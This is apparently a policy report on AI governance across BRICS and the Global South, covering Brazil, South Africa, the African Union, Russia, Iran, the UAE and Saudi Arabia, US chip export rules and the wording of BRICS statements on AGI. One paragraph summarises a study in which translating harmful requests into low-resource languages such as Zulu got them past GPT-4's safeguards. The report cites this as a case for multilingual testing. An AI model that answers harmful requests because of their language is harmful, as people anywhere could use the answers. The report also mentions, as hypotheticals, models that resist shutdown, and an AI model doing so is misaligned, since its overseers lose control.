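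Other technology bills have moved faster. In June a Chamber committee approved one on the rights of AI consumers, which covers human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). That month Ribeiro asked for priority for a separate bill on tax breaks for data centres (Sobreira, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, 2026). In early December the Chamber passed a law on competition between digital platforms, and Motta celebrated its approval (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). Deputies can evidently regulate technology companies when their leaders agree. They have not agreed on AI, and the disputes have been about free expression, copyright and the cost to business rather than catastrophic risk.

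Copyright may be the most expensive of these. The Senate committee's text would make developers pay for the protected books, songs and articles they train on, and companies can measure that cost much more easily than the cost of a duty to document foreseeable risks.

### Lula's argument and the R$23 billion plan

President Lula complained to the UN General Assembly in September 2024 that too few people control AI. He described an emerging "oligopoly of knowledge" and asked for intergovernmental rules in which every state has a say. Brazil raised the same concern in BRICS in 2025, when it steered the leaders' statement on AI.

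Concentrating frontier AI development in a few companies is itself a safety problem, because a handful of executives can take risks on behalf of everyone else. But it also makes inspection easier, since inspectors would have few companies to visit. A frontier developer in every region would address Lula's complaint, but an agreement to limit dangerous training would then involve many more parties to bind and check. Lula has not had to face this trade-off because Brazil is far from having such a developer.

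The Brazilian AI Plan, which the government presented in July 2024, sets out R$23 billion (about $4 billion) for 2024 to 2028, roughly three times India's budget for its AI mission.

| Part of the plan | Budget |
|---|---|
| AI for business innovation | R$13.8 billion |
| Infrastructure and development | R$5.8 billion |
| Better public services | R$1.8 billion |
| Training and education | R$1.2 billion |
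| Quick projects with immediate effect | R$0.4 billion |
| Support for regulation and governance | R$0.1 billion |

Some of the infrastructure money is for upgrading the Santos Dumont supercomputer in Petrópolis, which the government wants to make one of the world's five most powerful. Governance gets less than half of one per cent, part of which is for a centre on algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI. The centre could one day evaluate models, but its name reflects the same concerns as the bill. India gives safety a similarly small share but has no general AI bill before parliament.

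### No single Latin American view

Chile has followed Brazil most closely. In May 2024 its government sent Congress a bill that, like Brazil's, bans some uses of AI and puts duties on high-risk ones, and the lower house passed it in 2025. Chile's national AI centre leads Latam-GPT, an open language model built with institutions across the region to give Latin Americans a model trained on their own material. Peru has had an AI law since 2023 and detailed rules under it since September 2025.

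Colombia approved an AI policy in February 2025, before passing an AI law. The policy budgets about 479 billion pesos (some $115 million) up to 2030 and has a chapter on reducing risks, alongside others on data, research and skills. Mexico has no general AI law, although legislators have proposed dozens. In November 2025 the Mexican government announced a public supercomputer called Coatlicue.

These governments differ over how much to regulate, but they would all recognise Lula's complaint about dependence. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, does not share it, and has courted American technology companies with cheap energy and a promise of light regulation. In October 2025 OpenAI and an energy company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Argentina that could cost up to $25 billion. The letter does not oblige anyone to build the centre, but it is fair evidence that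 Milei wants to host frontier companies rather than restrain them.

Paraguay is even closer to Washington on AI. It voted with the United States against the UN's new expert panel on AI, and it recognises Taiwan rather than Beijing, which keeps it out of Chinese initiatives. It also offers data centres electricity from the Itaipú dam, which it shares with Brazil. Both countries could support a frontier safety rule if an American government proposed it, but they are unlikely to accept one from BRICS.

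### South Africa's withdrawn policy

Like Colombia, South Africa began with a policy document. A national summit in April 2024 led to a policy framework that August, according to Acts Online's *Withdrawal of Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The framework is a list of aims. Several concern growth, such as training more specialists and building digital infrastructure, and others concern fairness, privacy and transparency. Safety and security has its own heading, which is mostly about protecting AI systems from attack. Human control also has its own heading, under which the government wants a person to stay involved in critical decisions. Like the overrides in India's Guidelines, this guards against ordinary failures.

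The draft policy meant to build on the framework was withdrawn soon after it was published. *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (Nozulela, 2026) reports that Cabinet approved it in late March and on 1 April 2026, and that the government published it on 10 April with two months for comment. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) quotes the communications department calling it "a work-in-progress" and a point of departure.

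Journalists at News24 then checked the draft's references. At least 10% of the academic sources were fictitious, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue" but had damaged the policy's credibility, according to Mail & Guardian's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fake citations* (2026). A notice in the government gazette of 12 June made the withdrawal official, ITWeb (2026) reported.

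South African officials produced a national AI policy containing invented references, and cabinet approved it without anyone catching them, although a routine citation check could have found them. This embarrassing episode reveals more about capacity than about South Africa's views on frontier risk. A department that missed these errors would struggle to judge a frontier developer's safety report, where errors would be much harder to spot.

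South Africa's case also shows how loosely people count national AI policies. Jiang finds that every country on the official BRICS list has one, but this is true of South Africa only if its framework counts. DLA Piper, by contrast, treats the withdrawn draft as what would have made South Africa one of the few African countries with a national policy.

South Africa's data protection law does bind companies, and it restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. The data protection laws of Kenya and Nigeria have similar clauses. These laws are a stronger commitment than any African AI strategy, and they protect rights, so the common view is correct to that extent.

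### AI at the Johannesburg G20

South Africa had more success abroad. It chaired the G20 in 2025 and made AI and data the subject of one of its three task forces. At the Johannesburg summit in November, the leaders' declaration repeated the G20's usual language on safe and trustworthy AI, with human oversight and respect for rights. The new material was about access. An AI for Africa Initiative is meant to help the continent get computing power, skilled people and good data, and a Technology Policy Assistance Facility, working with UNESCO, is meant to advise governments writing AI policies. South Africa could use that advice itself after the events of April 2026.

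The United States boycotted the summit, with President Donald Trump accusing South Africa of persecuting its white minority, and objected to the other leaders adopting a declaration in its absence. Argentina sent its foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, who said Argentina could not endorse the declaration, mainly because of how it dealt with conflict in the Middle East.

Neither refusal was about AI, so neither is good evidence of what the US or Argentine government thinks of the AI for Africa programme. But the US refusal left the country with the most advanced AI developers and the most computing power outside a programme meant to share computing power. The United States took over the G20 chair in December 2025 and left South Africa out of its meetings.

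### The African Union and national strategies

In July 2024, the African Union (AU) endorsed a continental AI strategy that runs to 2030. The AU also asks member states to write their own. Reducing risk is one of the strategy's five main areas, alongside using AI's benefits, building skills and infrastructure, attracting investment and cooperating across borders. On risk, the AU worries mainly about bias, disinformation, lost jobs and damage to African languages and cultures. It also recommends technical standards for safe and secure systems, which would help against ordinary failures and some attacks.

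The strategy binds no government or company, and the AU has no laboratory that could evaluate a frontier model. The strategy's greatest value for frontier safety may be diplomatic, because the 55 states that agreed on it can negotiate as a bloc. So far they have mostly asked for data centres, but they could as easily ask for models to be tested for dangerous abilities.

National plans follow the same pattern:

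| Country | BRICS status | Main document | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | None | National strategy, March 2025 | Infrastructure, data, research |
| Nigeria | Partner | Draft national strategy, August 2024 | Infrastructure, adoption, responsible use |
| Rwanda | None | National policy, 2023 | Skills, public services, ethical guidelines |
| Egypt | Member | Second national strategy, January 2025 | Industry, skills, computing, governance |
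| Ethiopia | Member | National policy, June 2024 | Local research and public services |

Kenya is the most involved in frontier safety because it belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, though its strategy is still mainly a plan to become a regional centre for AI. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, has supported models in its own languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo.

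Rwanda hosted a continental AI summit in Kigali in April 2025, where African governments backed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI. In February 2026, Rwanda signed an agreement with Anthropic on using the company's models in health, education and government. A small country gets advanced AI sooner through such an agreement than by building its own. It also gets direct contact with a frontier developer, and could ask how the company tests its models.

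Egypt and Ethiopia belong to BRICS, but membership has had little visible influence on their AI plans. Egypt wants 30,000 AI specialists by 2030 and published a charter for responsible AI in 2023. Its foreign ministry raised AGI at the Security Council, a topic its domestic documents usually don't discuss. Ethiopia set up a national AI institute in 2020, but it works on local languages, farming and health rather than testing frontier systems.

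### African researchers who do work on catastrophic risk

A few African groups study the AI dangers that their governments mostly don't address. The ILINA Program in Nairobi researches the governance of advanced AI and runs fellowships for Africans who want to work on it. AI Safety South Africa, based in Cape Town, teaches courses on technical safety and policy. The University of Cape Town hosts an African hub on AI safety, peace and security, with money from Canadian and British public bodies. All are small, and much of their funding comes from outside the continent, which makes it easy for sceptical officials to call the subject imported.

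In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan, three researchers connected with ILINA, disputed the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe matter for preventing an AI catastrophe. They argued that companies depend on people and markets in many countries to build and use advanced models, and that coalitions of developing countries have shaped multilateral rules before. Their leading examples were India and Singapore, though, and the argument is weaker for a country that supplies few engineers and few customers.

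Researchers in Africa and Latin America have an advantage in testing AI models in their regions' languages. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Fewer than 1% of the requests got a harmful answer in English, compared with about half in Zulu. The figure rose to 79% when a request counted as successful if it worked in any of several such languages, including Guarani, which most Paraguayans speak. Developers have improved their safeguards since, so current models may do much better, but this needs to be checked, and a laboratory in San Francisco has few people who can judge an answer in Zulu. A safety institute in Pretoria or Asunción could do that work with modest computing power, and other countries would benefit too, because a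 model that helps with a weapon in any language is dangerous everywhere.

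## Russia, Iran and the Gulf states

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, far more than testing one, and the United States has the most say over who may buy them. Russia, Iran, the UAE and Saudi Arabia differ more in which chips the United States lets them buy than in what their ministers say about AI.

Jiang sorts BRICS countries into three patterns of dependence on Western technology. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE rely on it heavily and try to protect themselves, for example by negotiating contract clauses about future American restrictions. Brazil, South Africa and Egypt look for additional partners. Russia and Iran have lost most of their access and must supply themselves. The second group is loose, since Egypt invests in AI parks with Chinese companies while Brazil signs memoranda with European and American ones. But Jiang reasonably predicts that these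 patterns will make it hard for BRICS to buy chips jointly or share computing power.

### How the United States controls the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that frontier developers use, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. American export law still applies because the factories rely on American technology, so a seller in Taiwan or a reseller in Dubai may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce.

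Whether a licence is needed depends on the destination and on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered. BIS places countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, in Group D:5, and close partners in Group A:5. Both groups include BRICS members, as the UAE became the first Arab country in A:5 in July 2026, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026).

A Chinese company cannot avoid the license requirement for advanced chips by buying through a foreign subsidiary, because the requirement has covered such subsidiaries, wherever they are, since November 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026).

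US export licences can restrict who uses AI chips even after they are sold. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The Chinese importer must vet its own customers and keep prohibited ones, such as companies tied to foreign militaries, from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips* (2026).

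### Russia's chips and models

The United States and its allies cut Russia off from advanced chips after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Jiang reports that the Russian government has since put billions of roubles into domestic chips and worked with Sberbank and Yandex on a national cloud. But Russian factories were too far behind to take over production of the Elbrus-8C, a general-purpose processor from the 2010s that TSMC made until the sanctions.

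Chinese software is easier to get. At the end of 2024, President Vladimir Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI. Another Russian bank, T-Bank, built its T-Pro 2.0 model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. If Beijing restricts China's best future models, Russian developers could lose access too.

Russia's national AI strategy dates from 2019, and Putin approved a major revision in February 2024. It runs to 2030 and is mostly about growth. The government wants universities to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year, up from about 3,000 in 2022, and supercomputing capacity to reach at least one exaflop (a billion billion calculations per second). A single American machine, Frontier, passed that mark in 2022. The strategy also lists technological sovereignty among its principles and treats human-like "strong" AI as a difficult scientific problem.

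The Russian code of AI ethics, which Sberbank, Yandex and other companies signed in October 2021, is more specific about loss of control. It included a clause on recursive self-improvement four years before Guatemala proposed a red line on the same subject at the Security Council. Under the clause, developers should cooperate in identifying attempts to build strong AI and in preventing the threats it could pose, and the state is to control the use of such AI. This remedy assumes that the state can control a system its developers cannot. The code is also voluntary and covers only civilian systems.

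In a February 2024 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Putin said that nobody could stop AI research, just as nobody could have stopped gunpowder, but that states would agree on rules once they recognised the threat from uncontrolled development. He compared this to nuclear arms control. At Sberbank's AI conference in November 2025, he concentrated instead on independence, arguing that Russia needed its own language models because foreign ones could influence people's values.

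These statements are weak evidence that Russia would accept limits. Putin spoke of an agreement at some future point, once the need for it is recognized, and Russia has few advanced chips to give up in the meantime.

### Sovereign rules and unrestricted weapons

Russia argues that each state should decide its own AI controls. In its view, universal standards written in the West would let Western governments judge which Russian systems are trustworthy, much as sanctions let them decide which chips Russia can buy. When a UN committee adopted a Russian resolution on AI in November 2026, the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov said its supporters wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain countries and corporations, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The resolution did not cover military uses of AI.

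Russian diplomats argue that the existing laws of war are sufficient for autonomous weapons and that each state should choose how its commanders keep control of them. They prefer to discuss the subject in a Geneva expert group that decides by consensus, where Russia can block a result it dislikes. Russia is also fighting a war in which both sides depend on drones, so new limits would immediately constrain its forces.

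The two positions are consistent because both leave the state answerable to no outside authority. But if every government sets its own controls, the United States alone decides how safe American frontier models must be, and Russia has no say over the companies it complains about. A Russian government worried about losing control of AI would need some right to inspect other countries' laboratories, and would have to grant those countries the same right.

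### Iran

Iran has been under American technology sanctions for much longer than Russia. It adopted a national AI document in 2024. A 2022 law requires companies in critical industries to keep their data in Iran and submit to audits, and Iranian companies have used the law's framework to develop models with Russian research teams, according to Jiang.

In August 2024, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei warned Iran's cabinet that powerful countries might one day create an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and that Iran would then need permission to advance. He said Iran should therefore master the deeper layers of the technology first.

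Many safety researchers propose an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA to check dangerous projects. Khamenei expected such an institution to keep latecomers out. Iran's long nuclear dispute gives its leaders an unusually strong reason to think so, but India and Indonesia express a milder version of the same worry when they object to restrictions on access.

Iran has affected frontier AI more through military attacks than through its AI policy. After the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. These strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran and the UAE are both BRICS members, but in April Iran's armed forces released a video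 that named Stargate UAE, the UAE's largest AI project, as a possible target.

### What the Microsoft deal required of G42

The UAE has this access because of a choice it made two years earlier. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that used to work with both American and Chinese suppliers. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42.

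In return, G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and the Biden administration required G42 to remove equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, travelled to the UAE twice during the negotiations. Jiang quotes her as explaining that "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed a binding agreement, worked out with both governments, on security, customer checks and the responsible use of AI.

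A Microsoft executive told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that the UAE would find it increasingly difficult to return to Huawei because moving between cloud systems is expensive. Jiang presents the deal as American pressure that divides BRICS, while American officials were more directly worried that G42 would pass advanced technology to China. The UAE accepted a foreign government's veto over its suppliers, which it has not granted to BRICS.

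### Chips and power promised to the Gulf

President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a much larger project in May 2025. G42 would build a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus for AI data centres and operate it with American companies. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the U.S. Department of Commerce advertised the campus's ability to serve the Global South, since nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 km of it. But the announcement reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE promised to prevent diversion of the technology, and the two governments agreed to strengthen checks on customers.

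The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. In November 2025, the UAE's ambassador in Washington described such investments as part of a long-term strategy that also covers chip factories and critical minerals (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

Saudi Arabia made similar agreements through Humain, an AI company that its sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. Nvidia promised Humain a first delivery of 18,000 advanced chips and several hundred thousand over five years, and xAI later agreed to a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. The American government then had to approve the exports.

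| Promise | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi | May 2025 | Officials are considering spreading most of it around the country |
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first 1 GW | May 2025 | Under construction, with the first 200 MW due in 2026 |
| Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, for G42 | November 2025 | Approved; G42 has not needed licences since July 2026 |
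| Up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or the equivalent, for Humain | November 2025 | Approved, with security and reporting conditions |

The approvals in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* cap how many chips can be bought but don't show how many arrived. In November 2025, however, Microsoft disclosed that it had accumulated chips in the UAE equivalent to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older model, and had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more.

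Power has also arrived slowly. As of 26 October 2026, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, 4% of the planned campus, was still only expected, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

The Iranian attacks complicated the plan. Officials are considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains, according to Reuters' sources. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Spreading the campus over several sites would make it safer from missiles, but inspectors would have more places to visit if an agreement on frontier AI ever required them to check what runs there.

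The US has not published all of its conditions for exporting chips to the Gulf. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026) urged the Commerce Department to publish the security and reporting requirements for G42 and Humain. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies must report anything about dangerous models, or only about Chinese customers.

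In July 2026 the United States went further and let the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, buy AI chips without a licence, citing the UAE's help against Iran, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). BIS also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had used a digital currency linked to Trump's family for a $2 billion investment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the rule, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Access to chips can therefore depend on help in a war or on business ties, as well as on how safely a country would use them.

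The Gulf states are also becoming financiers of frontier AI. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A large shareholder could press OpenAI to be careful, but it would also lose money if a government stopped the company from releasing a model.

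### Emirati and Saudi policy on frontier risk

The UAE cabinet approved an official position on international AI policy in October 2024. It has six principles: advancement, cooperation, community, ethics, sustainability and security. Like India's MANAV, these are too general to show how the government would respond to a model that resists its operators. At home, the UAE has mainly issued guidance, such as its 2023 documents on deepfakes and generative AI.

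G42 has been more precise than the government. In February 2025 it published a frontier safety framework, a document setting out which abilities would make a model dangerous and how the developer would respond. G42 committed to checking whether its most capable models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. If a model crosses a threshold, G42 has to apply stronger security and restrict how people can use it. An internal board oversees the process. G42 did not include autonomous operation, the ability most relevant to loss of control, but said it might add it later.

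The UAE's national security adviser controls G42, so the company's voluntary framework is probably the best guide to how senior Emirati officials think about dangerous models. However, it covers only the models that G42 develops, and the most powerful models on the Abu Dhabi campus will probably belong to American companies with their own policies.

Saudi Arabia's plans could leave it with even less control over what happens in its data centres. In 2025 it proposed a Global AI Hub Law that would create three types of data centre for foreign users, called private, extended and virtual hubs, and let foreign states' laws apply to the data stored there. That would reassure a French ministry or an American bank worried about Saudi courts. But if a frontier developer trained a dangerous model in such a hub, the Saudi authorities might need another government's permission to inspect it.

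### The rule of 19 November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could legally rent access to them. A laboratory in Beijing, for example, could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia if someone else owned the chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

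*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, closes much of this gap. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies from China or another D:5 country. Because of a presidential order, the rule uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". The term covers ordinary AI chips and advanced models, not machines that surpass people.

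BIS measures the amount in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 15,832 TPP. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. That is less than 0.4% of the 200,000 chips that xAI had in Memphis in 2025, so the rule applies to customers far below frontier scale.

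According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold also applies to linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work among connected sites. A change of use can require a new licence, so an operator that bought chips to serve a local bank may need one before renting them to Alibaba. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed.

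A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. Amazon could therefore bring chips into São Paulo without a licence while a Brazilian competitor waited for one, an example that supports President Lula's complaint about an oligopoly.

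| Country | Access to advanced American chips after the November rule |
|---|---|
| Russia, Iran | Almost none |
| China | Licence required; case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips |
| Saudi Arabia, Egypt | Licence required |
| Brazil, Indonesia | Licence required, except for companies with American parents |
| UAE | No licence for the government and approved companies |

The restrictions on serving Chinese customers apply everywhere, including the UAE. They make data centre operators investigate who owns their customers, and they put pressure on host governments. BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export system.

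Suppose a Malaysian company rents 5,000 chips to a firm in Singapore that secretly works for a Chinese laboratory. Even if the Malaysian government has no view on frontier AI and no law about it, it now has a reason to find out who is using the chips, because the United States could otherwise make it harder for every data centre in Malaysia to buy more. This role comes from a foreign regulation that Malaysia did not negotiate.

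The rule restricts who can build frontier models more than how they build them. BIS's reasons include stopping rival states from using AI for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The rule's customer checks would not stop an American company from training a model in Abu Dhabi without testing whether the model would resist being shut down. The rule also formally removed the Biden administration's January 2025 control on exporting the trained parameters of some advanced models, which nobody had enforced.

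The customer checks could still be useful for safety. A host government that knows who is renting thousands of chips could more easily find a dangerous training run, if it ever wanted to look for one. For now, its main incentive is to screen for Chinese customers.

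## How BRICS agrees its joint statements, and what they say about advanced AI

Russia and the UAE have approved the same BRICS texts on AI, although Russia can buy almost no American AI chips and the UAE can buy them without a licence. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, they and the other members agreed on a paragraph about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They could agree partly because BRICS negotiators have established ways of wording texts to avoid points of dispute.

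### From the chair's draft to a joint text

The government chairing BRICS chooses the year's theme and writes the first draft of the joint statement. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, then negotiate it line by line, using a large amount of wording that ministers and working groups have already agreed. India held more than 400 meetings in thirty cities before and around the 2026 summit, according to the text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). The final declaration had 140 paragraphs, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni* (2026).

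The chair has the most influence at the start, because the other governments react to its draft. SAnews' *India to use BRICS Summit to advance Global South priorities* (2026) quotes an Indian official promising that the final document would cover "most of the issues affecting the developing world". Brazil made AI governance one of its six priorities for 2025, which helps explain why the leaders issued a separate statement on AI that year.

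Since any member can block a declaration, negotiators need ways to deal with a sentence that somebody dislikes. They can delete it, which leaves no trace in the final text, or they can keep it and weaken it. Xinhua's Chinese text of the New Delhi Declaration contains several examples of weakening:

- The leaders promised to pursue the UN's development goals in accordance with each country's own policies and laws, so no government has to change a law.
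- On the Middle East, they reaffirmed their respective national positions, as they had on Ukraine a year earlier.
- They took note of a proposal by South Africa and Brazil for an international panel on inequality. This acknowledges the proposal without supporting it.
- On the UN Security Council, the sentence that backs a greater role for Brazil and India speaks only for China and Russia. The other members did not have to take a view.

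Negotiators also reuse sentences. The main Rio declaration calls AI a "milestone opportunity to boost development towards a more prosperous future", as quoted in TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025). The separate AI statement uses the same phrase with "equitable" in place of "prosperous". Leaders can easily approve a sentence they have approved before, so requests for access to AI tend to carry over from one summit to the next. A new sentence about loss of control would need a government to propose it and no government determined to block it.

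### The Rio statement on AI

At the October 2024 summit in Kazan, BRICS leaders gave AI a modest place and treated it mainly as part of the digital economy. Sun (2025), in *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance*, calls the Rio statement the BRICS leaders' first consensus document on governing AI. The statement has 21 headed paragraphs, most of which are about development, fair markets, data, jobs, education and bias, with one about safety and one about AGI.

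The leaders presented the text as a set of guidelines "that strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain". No public record shows who asked for this limit, but Russia, which was fighting a war with drones, had an obvious reason to want it. The limit leaves some catastrophic risks outside the statement's scope. A general-purpose model might plan both supermarket deliveries and army supplies, but the guidelines would not apply if the army lost control of it.

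BRICS texts often include an exception close to a strongly worded sentence. For example, BRICS leaders wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and wrote that countries must avoid fragmented and duplicate efforts "at all costs". But the same paragraph also recognises "the complementary roles of regional and multi-stakeholder frameworks", which members that have since joined WAICO, which is outside the UN system, could cite to defend their choice.

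The leaders supported every country's right to set AI rules within its own jurisdiction, develop its own technology and protect its citizens from the risks. The right to set domestic rules does not extend to developers abroad. The leaders also wanted easier access to AI technology and "critical components", which in practice include chips.

The leaders encouraged open-source development "in line with national policies and priorities". They presented openness partly as a safety measure, arguing that it lets researchers scrutinise and audit AI systems. This is a reasonable argument, but they did not mention that nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. The qualification about national policies left China free to propose export controls on AI technology in October 2026 without contradicting the statement.

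The passage on human oversight comes closest to addressing loss of control. The leaders promised to foster a "harmonious human-machine relationship, with ultimate authority and oversight from humans". A developer whose model resisted being shut down would be failing to meet this principle. But the leaders did not ask developers to test for such resistance, so a company could endorse the principle without doing any testing.

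In the safety paragraph, the leaders agreed that countries should address "both immediate and long-term risks in accordance with national policies and security considerations". Long-term risks could include human extinction, so a government worried about extinction could fairly cite the phrase in a negotiation. The paragraph's examples of misuse are narrower. They are fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation, and do not include biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The reference to national policies and security also lets each government decide which risks to address and what to keep secret.

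### What the leaders agreed about AGI

The two-sentence paragraph on AGI is headed "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI". The leaders say it is crucial that researchers develop AGI ethically and that it be deployed in a responsible and trusted way, with the aim of speeding up economic growth, especially in developing countries. They also warn that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence".

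Both sentences are mainly about who benefits. Suppose an American company built an AGI that always obeyed its owners, and used it to take over the software, banking and pharmaceutical industries of Brazil and Indonesia. The leaders' warning describes this outcome well. It would not apply if the AGI stopped obeying the company, because the danger would no longer come from the owners' power.

The paragraph does not mention loss of control. The leaders did not call for a pause in development, evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves), or thresholds (levels of ability at which a developer would have to add safeguards or stop).

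In the paragraph on bias, the same leaders called for "robust tools" to find errors and "independent audit mechanisms" to check fairness, so a general dislike of testing does not explain their position on AGI. They could have asked for independent audits of AGI projects in almost the same words, but they did not. This suggests that they saw discrimination as a problem to measure and AGI mainly as a problem of distribution.

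Four other paragraphs of the statement, including the one on safety, contain an explicit reservation for national laws, policies or priorities, but the AGI paragraph does not. The most likely reason is that it places no duties on governments. It expresses a general hope that researchers will behave ethically, so governments don't need an exemption from it as they would from a duty to inspect laboratories, for example.

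The paragraph still has some value. Ten governments, including China's, treated AGI as a serious enough possibility to need caution, so a member would find it awkward to dismiss the subject as science fiction in a later negotiation. The leaders also said they were open to revising the guidelines and welcomed suggestions, particularly from other developing countries. Guatemala, which is outside BRICS, could therefore propose adding its red lines on self-improvement and self-replication without asking the leaders to start a new document.

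### The foreign ministers' failure in May 2026

When the foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026, India instead issued a "Chair's Statement and Outcome Document", which lcbackerblog (2026) reproduces. The host issues a chair's statement on its own authority, so ministers can disown paragraphs they dislike. TV BRICS's *BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs adopt joint statement* (2026) describes the document's 63 points as a coordinated position, which overstates what the ministers agreed.

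Divisions over the Iran war prevented BRICS members from agreeing on a joint statement, according to Al Jazeera, as quoted on lcbackerblog. Defence24's *BRICS summit reveals fault lines over Middle East* (2026) notes that there was no joint declaration and that India's own wording attributed differing views on the Middle East to "some members". India had also been in the chair eight months earlier, when BRICS foreign ministers agreed on a joint media statement in New York, so the war explains the failure better than India's handling of the talks does.

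Almost certainly, no government objected to the AI passage in the May document. In it, India recorded that AI could create major opportunities for growth and that countries should cooperate to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). The leaders approved very similar language in September. A government that had objected in May would have had to drop its objection within four months, with little visible in return.

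Negotiators also spent the last days before the summit on the war. Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) reports that Iran and the UAE hardened their positions at first and that India brought them together through back-channel talks. With the whole declaration at risk, negotiators had little reason to reopen a paragraph on AI that nobody opposed.

### What changed in New Delhi

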